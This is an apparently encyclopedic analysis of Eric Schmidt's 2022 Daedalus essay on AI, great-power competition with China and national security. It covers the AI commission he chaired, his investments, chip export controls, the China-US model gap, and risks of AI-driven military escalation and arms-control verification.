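# Eric Schmidt's 2022 Daedalus essay on AI, great-power competition and national security

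## The essay, its author and the National Security Commission on AI

*AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* is an essay by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, published in the spring 2022 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (volume 151, number 2, pages 288 to 298). The technologist James Manyika edited the issue, whose theme was "AI & Society". Schmidt consulted one of his sources in January 2022, and he states in an endnote that he wrote the essay before Russia invaded Ukraine that February. His lines about Russian cyber and disinformation activity in Ukraine are therefore a forecast.

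Schmidt argues that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, because AI brings large economic and military advantages to whoever uses it best, and that staying ahead requires a national strategy. He wants Washington to invest more in research and domestic chip production. He wants it to cut the technology links with China that create security risks and keep the rest, a policy he calls selective decoupling. Because AI could speed up wars and unsettle nuclear deterrence, he also wants the rivals to explore limits on its most dangerous military uses, even as they compete.

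Schmidt was Google's chief executive and chairman from 2001 to 2011, according to his official biography for a House hearing, *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair* (2023). He was then its executive chairman and later a technical adviser. He came to the subject of the essay through a series of public posts. *The Bridge Builder* (2022), Katrina Northrop's profile of him for the magazine *The Wire China*, dates his entry into national security to around 2016. That year, Defense Secretary Ashton Carter persuaded him to become the first chair of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the Pentagon on new technology. Schmidt toured more than 100 military bases in the job.

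Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent federal body whose work informs much of the essay, from 2019 to 2021. In October 2021, the month the commission closed, he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that continues the commission's work with money from a Schmidt family fund. About a dozen of the commission's staff joined SCSP, including its executive director, Yll Bajraktari. According to Northrop, Schmidt took the idea for SCSP from a project that Henry Kissinger and Nelson Rockefeller set up in the 1950s in response to the Cold War.

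### The commission and its report

Congress created the commission through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, one of the yearly laws that set US defense policy. It asked the commission to recommend how the country should develop AI to meet its security and defense needs. According to the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021), the mandate ranged from national competitiveness, research funding and workforce training to the ethics and risks of military use. Congress did not name China when it set up the commission, but the final report, as Northrop notes, does so more than 600 times.

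The commission had 15 members. According to NSCAI's list, congressional committees filled 12 of the seats, with nominations from both parties, and the Departments of Commerce and Defense filled the other three. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Other members came from universities, research institutes and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Four worked for large technology companies: Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy led Amazon's cloud business, Andrew Moore directed AI at Google Cloud, and Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

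The commissioners began work in the spring of 2019 and sent Congress recommendations as they went along. They approved the final report on March 1, 2021. It is 756 pages long, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Half of its 16 chapters cover defense and intelligence, and the other half cover the technology competition with China. The commissioners also included draft laws and executive orders in the report's "Blueprints for Action". Their drafting of legislation partly explains the later confusion over their influence.

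Schmidt, Work and two other commissioners summarized the commission's recommendations for two House subcommittees on March 12, in testimony titled *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Their central judgment was that China could pass the United States as the world leader in AI within ten years "if current trends do not change". Most of the recommendations are based on this conditional warning.

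The commissioners wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI by 2025. They asked Congress to double non-defense funding for AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, under the vice president, to write and oversee a national technology strategy. They also proposed new routes for technical talent into government: a Digital Service Academy to train employees, a civilian reserve corps for people from industry and universities, and a Digital Corps, modeled on the Army Medical Corps, for technologists already in service. They advised against a global ban on autonomous weapons, preferring common standards for testing and use.

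The commission intended its proposals to be ambitious. At the meeting where it approved the report, Work said that "incremental toggles" to research budgets would not be enough (Defense One, *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds*, 2021).

### What became of the recommendations

By 2026 the government had not clearly carried out any of the first four in full, though the talent proposals had made some progress. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, mentions provisions in the 2021 defense act on testing recruits for computational thinking and on training personnel departments to develop AI talent. But Congress did not found the academy, the most ambitious of the proposals, and there is no public sign that any president set up the council under the vice president.

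Funding fell far short of the plan's target, which was to double every year and reach $32 billion in 2026. That schedule implies about $2 billion in 2022. The Biden administration requested close to that amount for the year, $1.7 billion for civilian AI research, according to *Playing Both Sides* (2022) by Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group. Meeting the target would then have required funding to double in each of the next four years.

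Military readiness is harder to assess because Schmidt and colleagues did not say what level of each component the Pentagon would need to count as ready. They listed the components: shared digital infrastructure, a workforce with digital skills, faster purchasing, performance goals and a design for a joint warfighting network. People can therefore agree that the military used far more AI in 2025 than in 2021 and still disagree about whether it met the target.

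The usual figures for the commission's legislative influence look surprisingly large by comparison, and they differ from one another by a factor of ten, mostly because they are counts of different things.

- **19** is a count of recommendations in one law, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. The commission's former spokesperson, Tara Rigler, gave it to The Batch, and ExecutiveGov (2021), a trade news site, reported the commission's own version as "over 19". These came from the interim reports and memos, since Congress passed that act before the final report existed.
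- **54** comes from Northrop, who wrote in June 2022 that 54 "pieces of legislation written by the commission" had become law. The unit here seems to be draft text from the commission. Most of these pieces are probably provisions inside larger acts and not separate statutes.
- **Over 190** is the figure that The Batch relayed from the magazine *Wired*, as a number of laws in 2021 alone. That cannot be right as stated, because Congress enacted fewer than 100 public laws in the whole of that year.

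The last number probably comes from someone repeating a claim about bills as a claim about laws. Winters reproduces a post from the commission's Twitter account, dated September 22, 2021, claiming that its work had inspired "hundreds of bills--some already law". Most bills never pass, so a count of bills measures attention in Congress more than results. The figure of 19 is the safest of the three, since it has a clear unit and anyone can check it against a single statute. It is still a substantial number for an advisory body, since nobody acts on many of the reports such bodies produce. But Congress was evidently more willing to adopt the smaller provisions than the expensive or structural ones.

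Rigler also credited the commission with prompting the State Department to create a cyberspace bureau in January 2021. Government auditors later found that the department had not explained how the bureau would avoid interfering with another agency with a similar mission.

### What the essay takes from earlier texts

Readers of the commission's work will find much of the essay familiar. Schmidt cites the final report in his endnotes. Several passages also repeat, nearly word for word, two pieces of testimony from 2021 that he does not cite. One is the joint House testimony of March 12, and the other is *Emerging Technologies and Defense* (2021), which he gave to the Senate Armed Services Committee in a personal capacity on February 23.

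The chip passage is the clearest example. In all three texts, the United States led the microelectronics industry for decades but is now "almost entirely reliant on foreign sources" for the most advanced chips, and should stay "at least two generations ahead" of China. The warning about dependence on Taiwan appears in the February testimony and the essay but not in the March testimony. Elsewhere the changes are mostly editorial.

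| Subject | Testimony, 2021 | Essay, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What China could become within a decade | "the world's AI superpower" (February) | "the world's preeminent AI power" |
| What large technology firms cannot be expected to make | "big, nation-wide investments" (February) | "large, nationwide investments" |
| Why advanced chips matter | "critical for defense systems and everything else" (March) | "critical to everything from our defense systems to our smartphones" |
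| Who should join a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons | "Russia and China" (March) | "other states" |

The essay's omissions are more informative than its edits. In February 2021 Schmidt called the threat of Chinese leadership in key technologies "a national crisis" and asked for a 40 percent tax credit for chip factories and an extra $12 billion over five years for microelectronics research. The essay leaves out that phrase and both figures, as well as the $32 billion target, the 2025 deadline and the council under the vice president. This may suit an academic journal, but it leaves the essay with an ambitious goal and hardly any cost figures. Readers have to consult the commission's documents to learn what "a comprehensive national strategy" would involve.

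Schmidt's endnotes credit *The Age of AI*, the 2021 book he wrote with Kissinger and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, for some of the discussion of network platforms (digital services that become more valuable as more people use them, often across borders) and some of the ideas for reducing military risk. He refers readers to his 2020 chapter, "Building a New Technological Relationship and Rivalry", for his five-part formula for technology relations with China. The essay's main outside data come from the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries by the news company Tortoise Media.

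Officials often reuse their own testimony, and there is nothing improper about it, but it limits how much the essay adds as evidence. The warning about China appears in the commission's report, both testimonies and *Daedalus*, which is closer to one assessment repeated four times than to four separate assessments. The commission's version is the strongest evidence of the four because 15 people with different backgrounds agreed to it.

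### Schmidt's investments and the question of disclosure

The author note in *Daedalus* lists Schmidt's past posts at Google and its parent company, Alphabet, his foundations, his books and his two chairmanships. It does not include his investments in AI companies, which critics had been pointing to since his time at the commission.

EPIC was the most persistent of them. It sued the commission in 2019 for access to its meetings and records, and a federal court ordered the commission to open both to the public. Winters reports that Schmidt's financial disclosure on joining the commission ran to 38 pages, far longer than those of his colleagues, and that the government withheld all of it when EPIC asked for a copy. In the preface to their final report, the commissioners said they were committed to transparency, citing five public plenary sessions, more than 2,500 released pages and over 700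 pages of drafts open to comment. They did not mention the lawsuit. The commission did publish a great deal, some of it because a judge required it, but the public still could not see its chair's financial disclosure.

Other records show some of his holdings. Winters lists stakes in Rebellion Defense, which builds AI for the military, in the AI company Abacus.AI and in Sandbox AQ. Sandbox AQ spun off from Alphabet in 2022, after the commission had closed, so that stake is weak evidence of a conflict during his term. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* summarizes another outlet's finding that his venture funds and others in which he had a stake had backed at least 57 companies. Other people may have chosen some of those investments.

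In December 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the matter with the Defense Department. Citing press reports, she wrote that Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies and that he stood to benefit from the spending the commission had urged. She said his investments and the lack of disclosure "create the appearance" of influence-peddling, according to her office's release, *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest* (2022). The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, made a similar argument about federal chip subsidies in *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, saying that Schmidt helped shape the law and that his network of investments could gain from it.

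The same group also examined his dealings with China in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, published in April 2024. It used tax filings to show that a nonprofit controlled by Schmidt and his wife put nearly $17 million in 2019 into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI holdings. It also obtained emails from September 2019 in which an employee of Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic venture, asked the commission's staff to suggest people he might meet in China "in a personal capacity". A research director agreed to help. Schmidt was in China from November 19 to 24 and met at least two investors in Chinese AI. About two weeks before the trip, the commission had sent Congress an interim report warning about strategic competition with China.

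All of this happened while he was chair. Federal ethics rules bar such appointees from using staff time for private purposes, so it is fair to ask whether he broke them. But the emails do not show what help the staff gave, and the Tech Transparency Project cites no official finding of a violation. SCSP declined to comment to the group, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

A spokesperson for Schmidt had answered the wider charge two years earlier, telling Northrop that his charitable work met "all applicable legal and ethical requirements" and complaining of critics who had no interest in solving the country's competitive problems. A spokesperson for SCSP said that commissioners generally avoided discussing individual companies and would recuse themselves if they saw a conflict. Northrop found no evidence that Google, or any company Schmidt had invested in, received special treatment from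 the government.

At least two commissioners, Moore of Google and Horvitz of Microsoft, abstained from chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts, VentureBeat reported. According to NSCAI's contents page, chapter 2 covers the digital foundations of future defense, and chapter 11 covers new federal money and computing infrastructure for AI research. Cloud companies had an obvious interest in both. VentureBeat does not name Schmidt among those who abstained, though by Northrop's figures he still owned about $5.3 billion of Alphabet stock in 2022.

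That holding also bears on the essay, in which Schmidt warns that antitrust action against large American platforms may conflict with the drive for strategic preeminence. Readers would want to know that he had billions of dollars in one of those platforms, but the author note gives only his former job titles. That alone seems a strong reason for fuller disclosure, whatever one thinks of his motives.

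Schmidt's financial interests are a poor guide to whether he is right. His known interests conflict, since American AI companies would gain from the federal spending he recommends, while a fund full of Chinese AI companies could lose from tighter export controls. Readers can also check many of his claims for themselves, such as where the most advanced chips are made. Disclosure matters most when they have only his judgment to rely on. The clearest example is his forecast that China could overtake the United States within a decade, which has no endnote in the essay and takes its wording from his own testimony. Jeffrey Ding, a Stanford researcher who follows Chinese AI closely, rejected the commission's version of the forecast in 2022. He told Northrop that there was "an incentive to trump up China's AI capabilities" and that he expected the American lead to last.

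## Commercial rivalry and partial separation from China

Schmidt's economic argument begins with network platforms and ends with a policy toward China. He does not number his premises, but there are four:

1. A platform becomes more attractive as more people join it, so a few large providers come to dominate each service.
2. Many countries therefore depend on platforms that foreign companies design and host.
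3. A rival state could use that dependence. It could withhold a service in a crisis, harvest users' data or extend parts of its own system of control abroad.
4. Only the United States and China have the resources to lead the world in AI, and China could overtake the United States within a decade.

He concludes that Washington should combine selective decoupling with more federal investment. His formula for technology relations with China has five parts:

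1. Cut specific links that create unacceptable vulnerabilities, such as those with clear military uses.
2. Continue cooperative research that brings both countries significant benefits.
3. Continue trade between the two technology sectors.
4. Collaborate more on shared scientific challenges.
5. Spend more federal money on research and development, to help the United States win platform competitions.

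The formula gives officials little help in deciding which links to cut. An advanced AI chip has obvious military uses, and it is also one of the most valuable things an American company can sell to China. An official could cite part 1 to ban the sale or part 3 to allow it, and American governments have since both banned and allowed such sales.

### Can a state use a platform as a weapon?

The first premise describes social networks and app stores fairly well, but it is easy to overstate. In his February 2021 Senate testimony, Schmidt warned of a "winner-take-all dynamic" in sectors with strong network effects and said that the United States would find it hard to catch up if China took the lead. Network effects help incumbents, but they evidently don't keep out every newcomer. TikTok entered the American market long after Facebook and YouTube and still gained more than 100 million users there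 within a few years.

The second premise is safer to assume. Europe had no global platforms of its own when Schmidt wrote, which he attributed partly to its many languages and separate national regulators. He thought India was large enough to support independent platforms.

The threats in the third premise vary widely in plausibility. Schmidt calls the power to withhold a platform "hypothetical", but it had some precedent, though the clearest example was American. In 2019 the US government restricted exports to Huawei, and Google stopped supplying its apps for the company's new phones. Huawei's phone sales outside China collapsed, but the company built its own operating system, and other Chinese companies had a new reason to avoid American software.

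The usual problem with threatening to withdraw a platform is that carrying out the threat costs the platform's owner revenue and gives every other foreign customer a reason to leave. The target may also be able to retaliate. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a newsletter post, describes the United States easing its own technology threats to persuade adversaries "not to cripple vital parts of the U.S. economy". Such a threat is probably most credible in a war or close to one, when the two sides have little trade left to lose. What the platform does also matters, since losing a payment system would hurt a country far more than losing a video app.

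Data harvesting is a more credible danger, since a state can do it quietly while the platform keeps making money. In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its US business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law on the ground of this danger. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. The deal closed in January 2026, giving investors including Oracle control of a new American company. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new owners.

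The deal is close to what Schmidt meant by selective decoupling, since it moved control of the data and left the service running. It also gave Beijing some leverage that the essay only touches on. China had put recommendation algorithms under export control in 2020, so its government could have blocked a sale that included the algorithm and never had to threaten American users with losing the app.

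### Why AI models differ from platforms

Schmidt wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and his commercial argument does not discuss AI models as products, but it applies to some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic run their leading models on servers they control, so they can cut off a customer and see what users type. A country that relies on those models has the same kind of dependence Schmidt describes, but on American companies.

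China's best-known models are mostly open-weight. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) defines these as models whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Developers cannot take back a downloaded copy, and a model running offline sends no data back to its developer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal.

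Schmidt's essay contains a fact that supports this objection. In his passage on weapons, he notes that trained AI systems can be "copied easily and run on relatively small machines", which he treats as a problem because it makes arms control harder. The same fact is reassuring to a customer worried about losing access.

Network effects are also weaker for models, because a chatbot stays useful even if a user's friends prefer a different one. At an SCSP event in May 2026, Schmidt counted four or five very powerful models in the United States and at least three in China, according to Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, a machine transcript of the talk. That is more competition than is typical among search engines or social networks.

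One remaining kind of dependence is influence over content. A developer can train political assumptions into a model, and they remain when someone downloads the weights. Schmidt said at the same event that most of the world's models might end up being Chinese because open models are cheaper, and he asked what would happen if their developers had trained them on different values. Users can retrain an open-weight model, but most of them probably won't.

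Users abroad also depend on China for the next version of its models. Beijing could restrict the export of new models, as it did with recommendation algorithms in 2020, but it could not take back the ones users already have. Those would gradually go out of date, which is a much weaker threat than a sudden shutdown and leaves time to find another supplier.

### What the Global AI Index can support

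Schmidt's main data for the fourth premise come from the Global AI Index. The edition he used ranked countries on 143 indicators, in areas such as talent, infrastructure, research, government strategy and commercial activity. The United States came first overall and China second, well ahead of about ten American allies and partners. The American lead over China was widest in talent, where the US score was five times China's. India came second in talent, and Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and France also scored above China.

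The index ranked the Netherlands above China in AI talent, which is hard to believe in any sense that matters for a contest between great powers. Schmidt says in the same essay that China was a peer in some areas of AI research and ahead in certain applications, so either talent matters less than he thought or the index missed much of China's.

The second explanation seems more likely. The talent category covers everyone from leading research scientists to working developers, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place*, which describes a later edition. There is no census of such people, so compilers of rankings tend to count their online profiles and activity. Tortoise seems to have relied heavily on sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub. Many Chinese engineers have little presence on LinkedIn, which closed its Chinese social network in 2021, while Indian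 engineers use it a great deal.

Other rankings that favor India have similar limits. The analytics firm Zeki tracks talent outside China (ThePrint, 2026), so its figures cannot show whether India is ahead of China. It ranked India second in 2025, with 50,460 AI researchers and inventors to America's 220,520. The Free Press Journal (2026) reported that Stanford's Global Vibrancy Index puts India ahead of the United States on talent because of India's scores for AI skills and hiring. Those scores measure how common AI skills and hiring are, and a country can do well on them without having many leading researchers.

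Each overall score is also a weighted sum, so a country's position depends partly on how important the compilers think each category is. Puerta Pereira (2025), in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, lists two limitations of the Global AI Index: users cannot adjust the weights, and many of the indicators are not about AI. Erkkilä (2023) criticizes AI indicators more broadly for presenting a supposed revolution in the familiar terms of economic competitiveness and "talent competition". Schmidt was using a tool designed to rank competitors, so he could hardly learn from it whether competition was the right way to think about AI.

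The latest edition appears to be the sixth, which Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* credits to Tortoise and the *Observer*. Taiwan News reports that it covers 93 countries and uses 108 indicators. The United States and China are still first and second, followed by Singapore, Britain and South Korea. Taiwan is 16th, and India ranks below it. The United States still leads in talent, but the public summaries do not give the size of its lead, so it is unclear whether the fivefold gap has lasted.

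This evidence cannot show whether China is about to overtake the United States. Schmidt admits that the index is a snapshot, and its indicators have changed too much for comparing scores across years to mean much. The South China Morning Post's *Second-place China to overtake the US in global AI race* reported that an early edition did forecast that China would pass the United States in five to ten years on its current trajectory, but Schmidt does not cite this forecast.

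A Chinese state research institute publishes a more useful series of scores. Its 2026 report gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49, according to *Global AI Innovation Index Report 2026 Released* (Liu Yin, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper. The gap shrank from 22.02 points in 2023 to 19.96 in 2024 and 17.95 in 2025. At that rate, the two countries would draw level around 2034, slightly after Schmidt's decade ends. I would not put much weight on that date, because it rests on only three data points, but the narrowing gap supports him.

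Schmidt's more modest lesson from the index is that the United States must keep attracting talented people. Later evidence makes this look more urgent. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the country still has more AI researchers and developers than any other, but the number moving there has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

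The best late-2026 estimate is that China's leading open-weight model is about three months behind the best American models, measured by public release dates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) identified when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common scale. On December 3, the open-weight leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

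Three months may be too flattering to China. American labs may have stronger models that they have not released, as Raschka notes. The gap also depends on the test:

- The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, using its own index of general capability.
- For cyber skills the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The top open-weight model there is also Chinese.
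- An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private figure may be closer to the truth.

However, these comparisons leave out Chinese models whose weights are not public, and one of those could be closer to the frontier. Stanford HAI also found a small gap in March 2026, when Anthropic's top model led by 2.7 percent. By its measure, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, but Raschka puts the same model 130 days behind at its release. By either measure, China has stayed close without taking a lasting lead, and Schmidt's forecast could still come true by 2032.

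Schmidt now gives a similar figure himself. A clip of him discussing Chinese AI became a trending topic in China on June 25, 2026. The technology site ITHome traced it to an SCSP expo in Washington that May, in *Former Google CEO Schmidt Criticizes Chinese Open-Source AI* (2026). SCSP posted the full conversation, with the journalist Thom Shanker, on its YouTube channel on May 13. An SCSP Instagram post from the same day says the talk took place "last week", and SCSP's schedule dates the expo to May 6 to 9, so he spoke on one of those four days.

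In the recording, Schmidt said he had strongly favored the restrictions on chip sales to China. They had seemed to work, he said, but the policy was "largely beginning to not work". He said Chinese engineers had built models close to the best American ones on much weaker hardware, using Huawei's Ascend chips and new software to get around the chips' limitations. A year earlier, he had thought China was one to two years behind, but he said the latest analysis, which he did not name, put it within six months.

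Only Schmidt's new figure fits the other estimates. If DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, China was not one to two years behind that spring, at least in public models. Much of China's apparent catching up may be Schmidt correcting his own estimate. Fortune (2025) reported that in a talk at the June 2025 expo, he treated a rival six months behind as part of a hypothetical scenario.

### Federal money and chip controls

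Schmidt's proposals for federal investment have had more success in chip manufacturing than in research computing. Northrop wrote in June 2022 that the commission's report had heavily influenced the China competition bill then before Congress. That August, the bill's chip provisions became law in the CHIPS and Science Act, with $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies and a 25 percent tax credit for chip factories. Schmidt had asked for 40 percent in 2021, and Congress raised the credit to 35 percent in 2025. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona, though it introduces its newest processes in Taiwan first. American dependence on Taiwanese chips, which worried Schmidt, has decreased, but a war over Taiwan would still be a disaster for the American AI industry.

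Schmidt's other example was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics and small companies the computing power and data that only large firms can afford. He writes that Congress requested it in 2020, but Congress only set up a task force to plan it. In January 2023 the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation began a pilot a year later, but it relied partly on computing time donated by technology companies, so it was far from an alternative to them. By the end of 2025 Congress had still not passed a bill to make the program permanent.

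The essay mentions export controls only in passing, as one of the "targeted tools" for protecting critical industries, yet they became the most important part of American policy. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them. Nvidia responded with slower chips designed to comply with the rules, and the government banned those a year later. The Trump administration blocked another slower Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue.

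The case that controls slowed China rests mainly on China's shortage of computing power. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes limited access to leading chips for training and running models. A researcher at the state institute behind the Chinese index also named high-performance computing as a weakness, according to Liu, and Chinese officials have little reason to exaggerate the problem. The same report puts the United States far ahead in the size and growth of its AI computing clusters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called selling chips to China "mortgaging our future", according to Longport's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt*.

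People who think the controls spurred China cite what its engineers achieved with limited access to chips. Huawei has designed a cluster that links up to 8,192 of its own chips, which partly makes up for the weakness of each one. According to Liu, leading Chinese models get 30.4 percent more performance from each unit of training compute than American ones, and cost about a quarter as much to use. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, argued that restrictive export policies could give Huawei a decisive advantage.

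The efficiency figure is weaker than it looks because the institute divides a model's score by the compute used to train it. Scores rise more slowly than compute, so any developer that uses less compute will tend to look efficient. The controls also cannot be the only cause of Huawei's progress, since China had been funding a domestic chip industry for years before October 2022. Schmidt mentions its "enormous financial commitment" in the essay. The controls did, however, give Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy Huawei's chips.

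The controls probably slowed China's access to computing power and sped up its search for substitutes. A gap of a few months does not show that the controls failed, because nobody knows how large it would be if Chinese labs had been free to buy the best chips all along. DeepSeek's early success is also poor evidence of failure, because the company trained the model behind R1 on Nvidia H800s, one of the slower chips that American rules allowed until October 2023.

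## Military instability and limits on AI weapons

Schmidt sorts the military dangers of AI by intensity, from cyberattacks and disinformation, through conventional war, to nuclear escalation. At the first two levels, he sees speed as the main problem, because machines can act before anyone has judged what is happening. At the nuclear level, he worries more that AI could make hidden weapons easier to detect.

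### From a false alarm to a cyber exchange

AI could let attackers exploit weaknesses so quickly that the defender has no time to evaluate the warning signs. A state that waits might lose the ability to respond at all. Schmidt therefore expects some states to build systems that scan for attacks and to let those systems strike back, perhaps before an attack has landed. He doesn't work through a specific case.

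1. A criminal group breaks into the first state's power grid, routing its traffic through servers in the second state.
2. The first state's system classifies the intrusion as a military attack and disables those servers. No official has seen the alarm yet.
3. The second state's system detects an attack from a known rival. It strikes back at a wider set of targets, because it cannot tell how much more is coming.
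4. The first state's system treats this as confirmation of the original alarm and escalates.
5. Officials on both sides arrive to find serious damage, along with accurate logs showing that the other state attacked.

The only mistake is in step 2. After that, both systems are responding to real attacks, so better detection would not stop the exchange. Pausing for human review before step 2, or allowing the system to block traffic but not strike back, probably would. But a state that fears a disabling first strike has a reason to refuse both safeguards.

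Human review has prevented a disaster before. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He had only minutes to decide, and an automated cyber exchange might allow even less time.

Automated counterattack would take away officials' choice of how to respond to a cyberattack. Schmidt discusses NotPetya, malware that Russia released in 2017 and that did billions of dollars of damage around the world. Western officials had months to choose a response, and their governments responded with sanctions and indictments. A sceptic could cite this case to argue that cyberattacks rarely lead to war. It is good evidence that governments can show restraint when officials have time to decide.

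### Conventional war

In conventional war, Schmidt expects opposing AI systems to cause trouble when they interact. Each side can test its own systems but not how they will behave with the other side's, and they may misread each other's signals. A faster war also leaves less time to de-escalate. The danger grows if militaries rush to field systems that their operators don't understand.

Financial markets have had a mild version of this problem. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and American share prices plunged within minutes. A futures exchange then paused trading in one key contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Two armies have no shared exchange that can impose a pause on both.

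Arms control experts suggested something similar to the commission in November 2020, at a meeting organized by the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group. They wanted automated "tripwires" in command systems to block escalatory moves until a human approved them. In *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, an article for the association's magazine, Klare (2021) writes that they feared commanders on both sides would rely on such systems until humans could no longer understand the fighting, possibly leading to unintended nuclear use. Tripwires would restrict each side less than a ban, but each would have to trust that the other had installed them.

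### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. States protect it by hiding some missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers. If AI made these easy to find, a rival might hope to destroy them all in one strike, and their owner might feel pressure to use them before losing them. Either would weaken strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear rivals have little reason to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. Schmidt calls some of these concerns "largely theoretical for now".

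Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, makes the same argument in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He warns that the problem gets worse if a state combines AI tracking with automated launch decisions. He also sees possible benefits, such as more reliable early warning and better monitoring of arms agreements, but expects the risks of faster decisions and less human involvement to outweigh them.

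The political scientist James Fearon is less worried. He argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces and that even superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) would struggle to overcome them. His argument appears in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

Arithmetic supports Fearon. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 95 percent per launcher, it falls below 1 percent. The attacker would be risking its own cities on those odds, and the defender could reduce the attacker's chances further by adding decoys or launchers.

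The assumption of independence is the weak point, because a detection method that beats one launcher's camouflage will probably beat the rest too, so the attacker's true odds could be much better. Rendall and colleagues also reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon's case seems stronger for peacetime, when states have years to adapt, than for a crisis in which a leader must decide whether the other side has made a breakthrough.

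Some countermeasures are also destabilizing. According to Kimball (2026) in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the most obvious way to protect a deterrent from better detection is to build more weapons, and the United States, China and Russia already want to upgrade their arsenals to fill what they see as gaps in deterrence.

### Verifying limits on AI

Schmidt would first try to limit the most destabilizing uses of AI through "some form of AI arms control", and fall back on confidence-building measures if that proves too ambitious. Any restraint has to be reciprocal, but compliance would be hard to verify. Trained AI systems are far easier to copy and hide than warheads, which inspectors can count and whose yields they know. Schmidt thinks that detecting such a system, or proving that it is absent, is "difficult or impossible with present technology". A change of software might also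 switch the same drone from reconnaissance to lethal attack.

Schmidt nevertheless calls the search for mutual restraint and verification "difficult but imperative". The phrase is better read as a research agenda than as a call for a binding treaty now, because he asks for more technical research and for early talks in which each side learns roughly what the other is doing. The commission had reached a similar position. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, describes AI arms control as "currently technically unverifiable" and recommends that the Defense and Energy Departments develop ways to show that a weapon works as intended without revealing its secrets.

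Recent research on verification has concentrated on an easier target, the advanced chips used to train leading AI systems. Running a system may take little computing power, but training a leading one takes thousands of these chips, which are expensive, come from few suppliers and sit in data centers that use a lot of electricity. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works and finds several proposals that treat chips as arms controllers treat fissile material, the scarce input a state needs for a bomb.

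The most detailed plan is probably *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. They describe six largely independent layers of checks, so if one fails, another might still catch a violation. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Baker and colleagues say much of the technology does not exist yet or still needs serious testing.

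Even if all six layers worked, they would cover only part of what Schmidt wants to limit. Inspectors could learn that a state had trained a very large model, but not whether its drones choose their own targets, because the software for that can be small. Chip monitoring is therefore a promising way to enforce limits on the most capable models, but it would work poorly for autonomous weapons.

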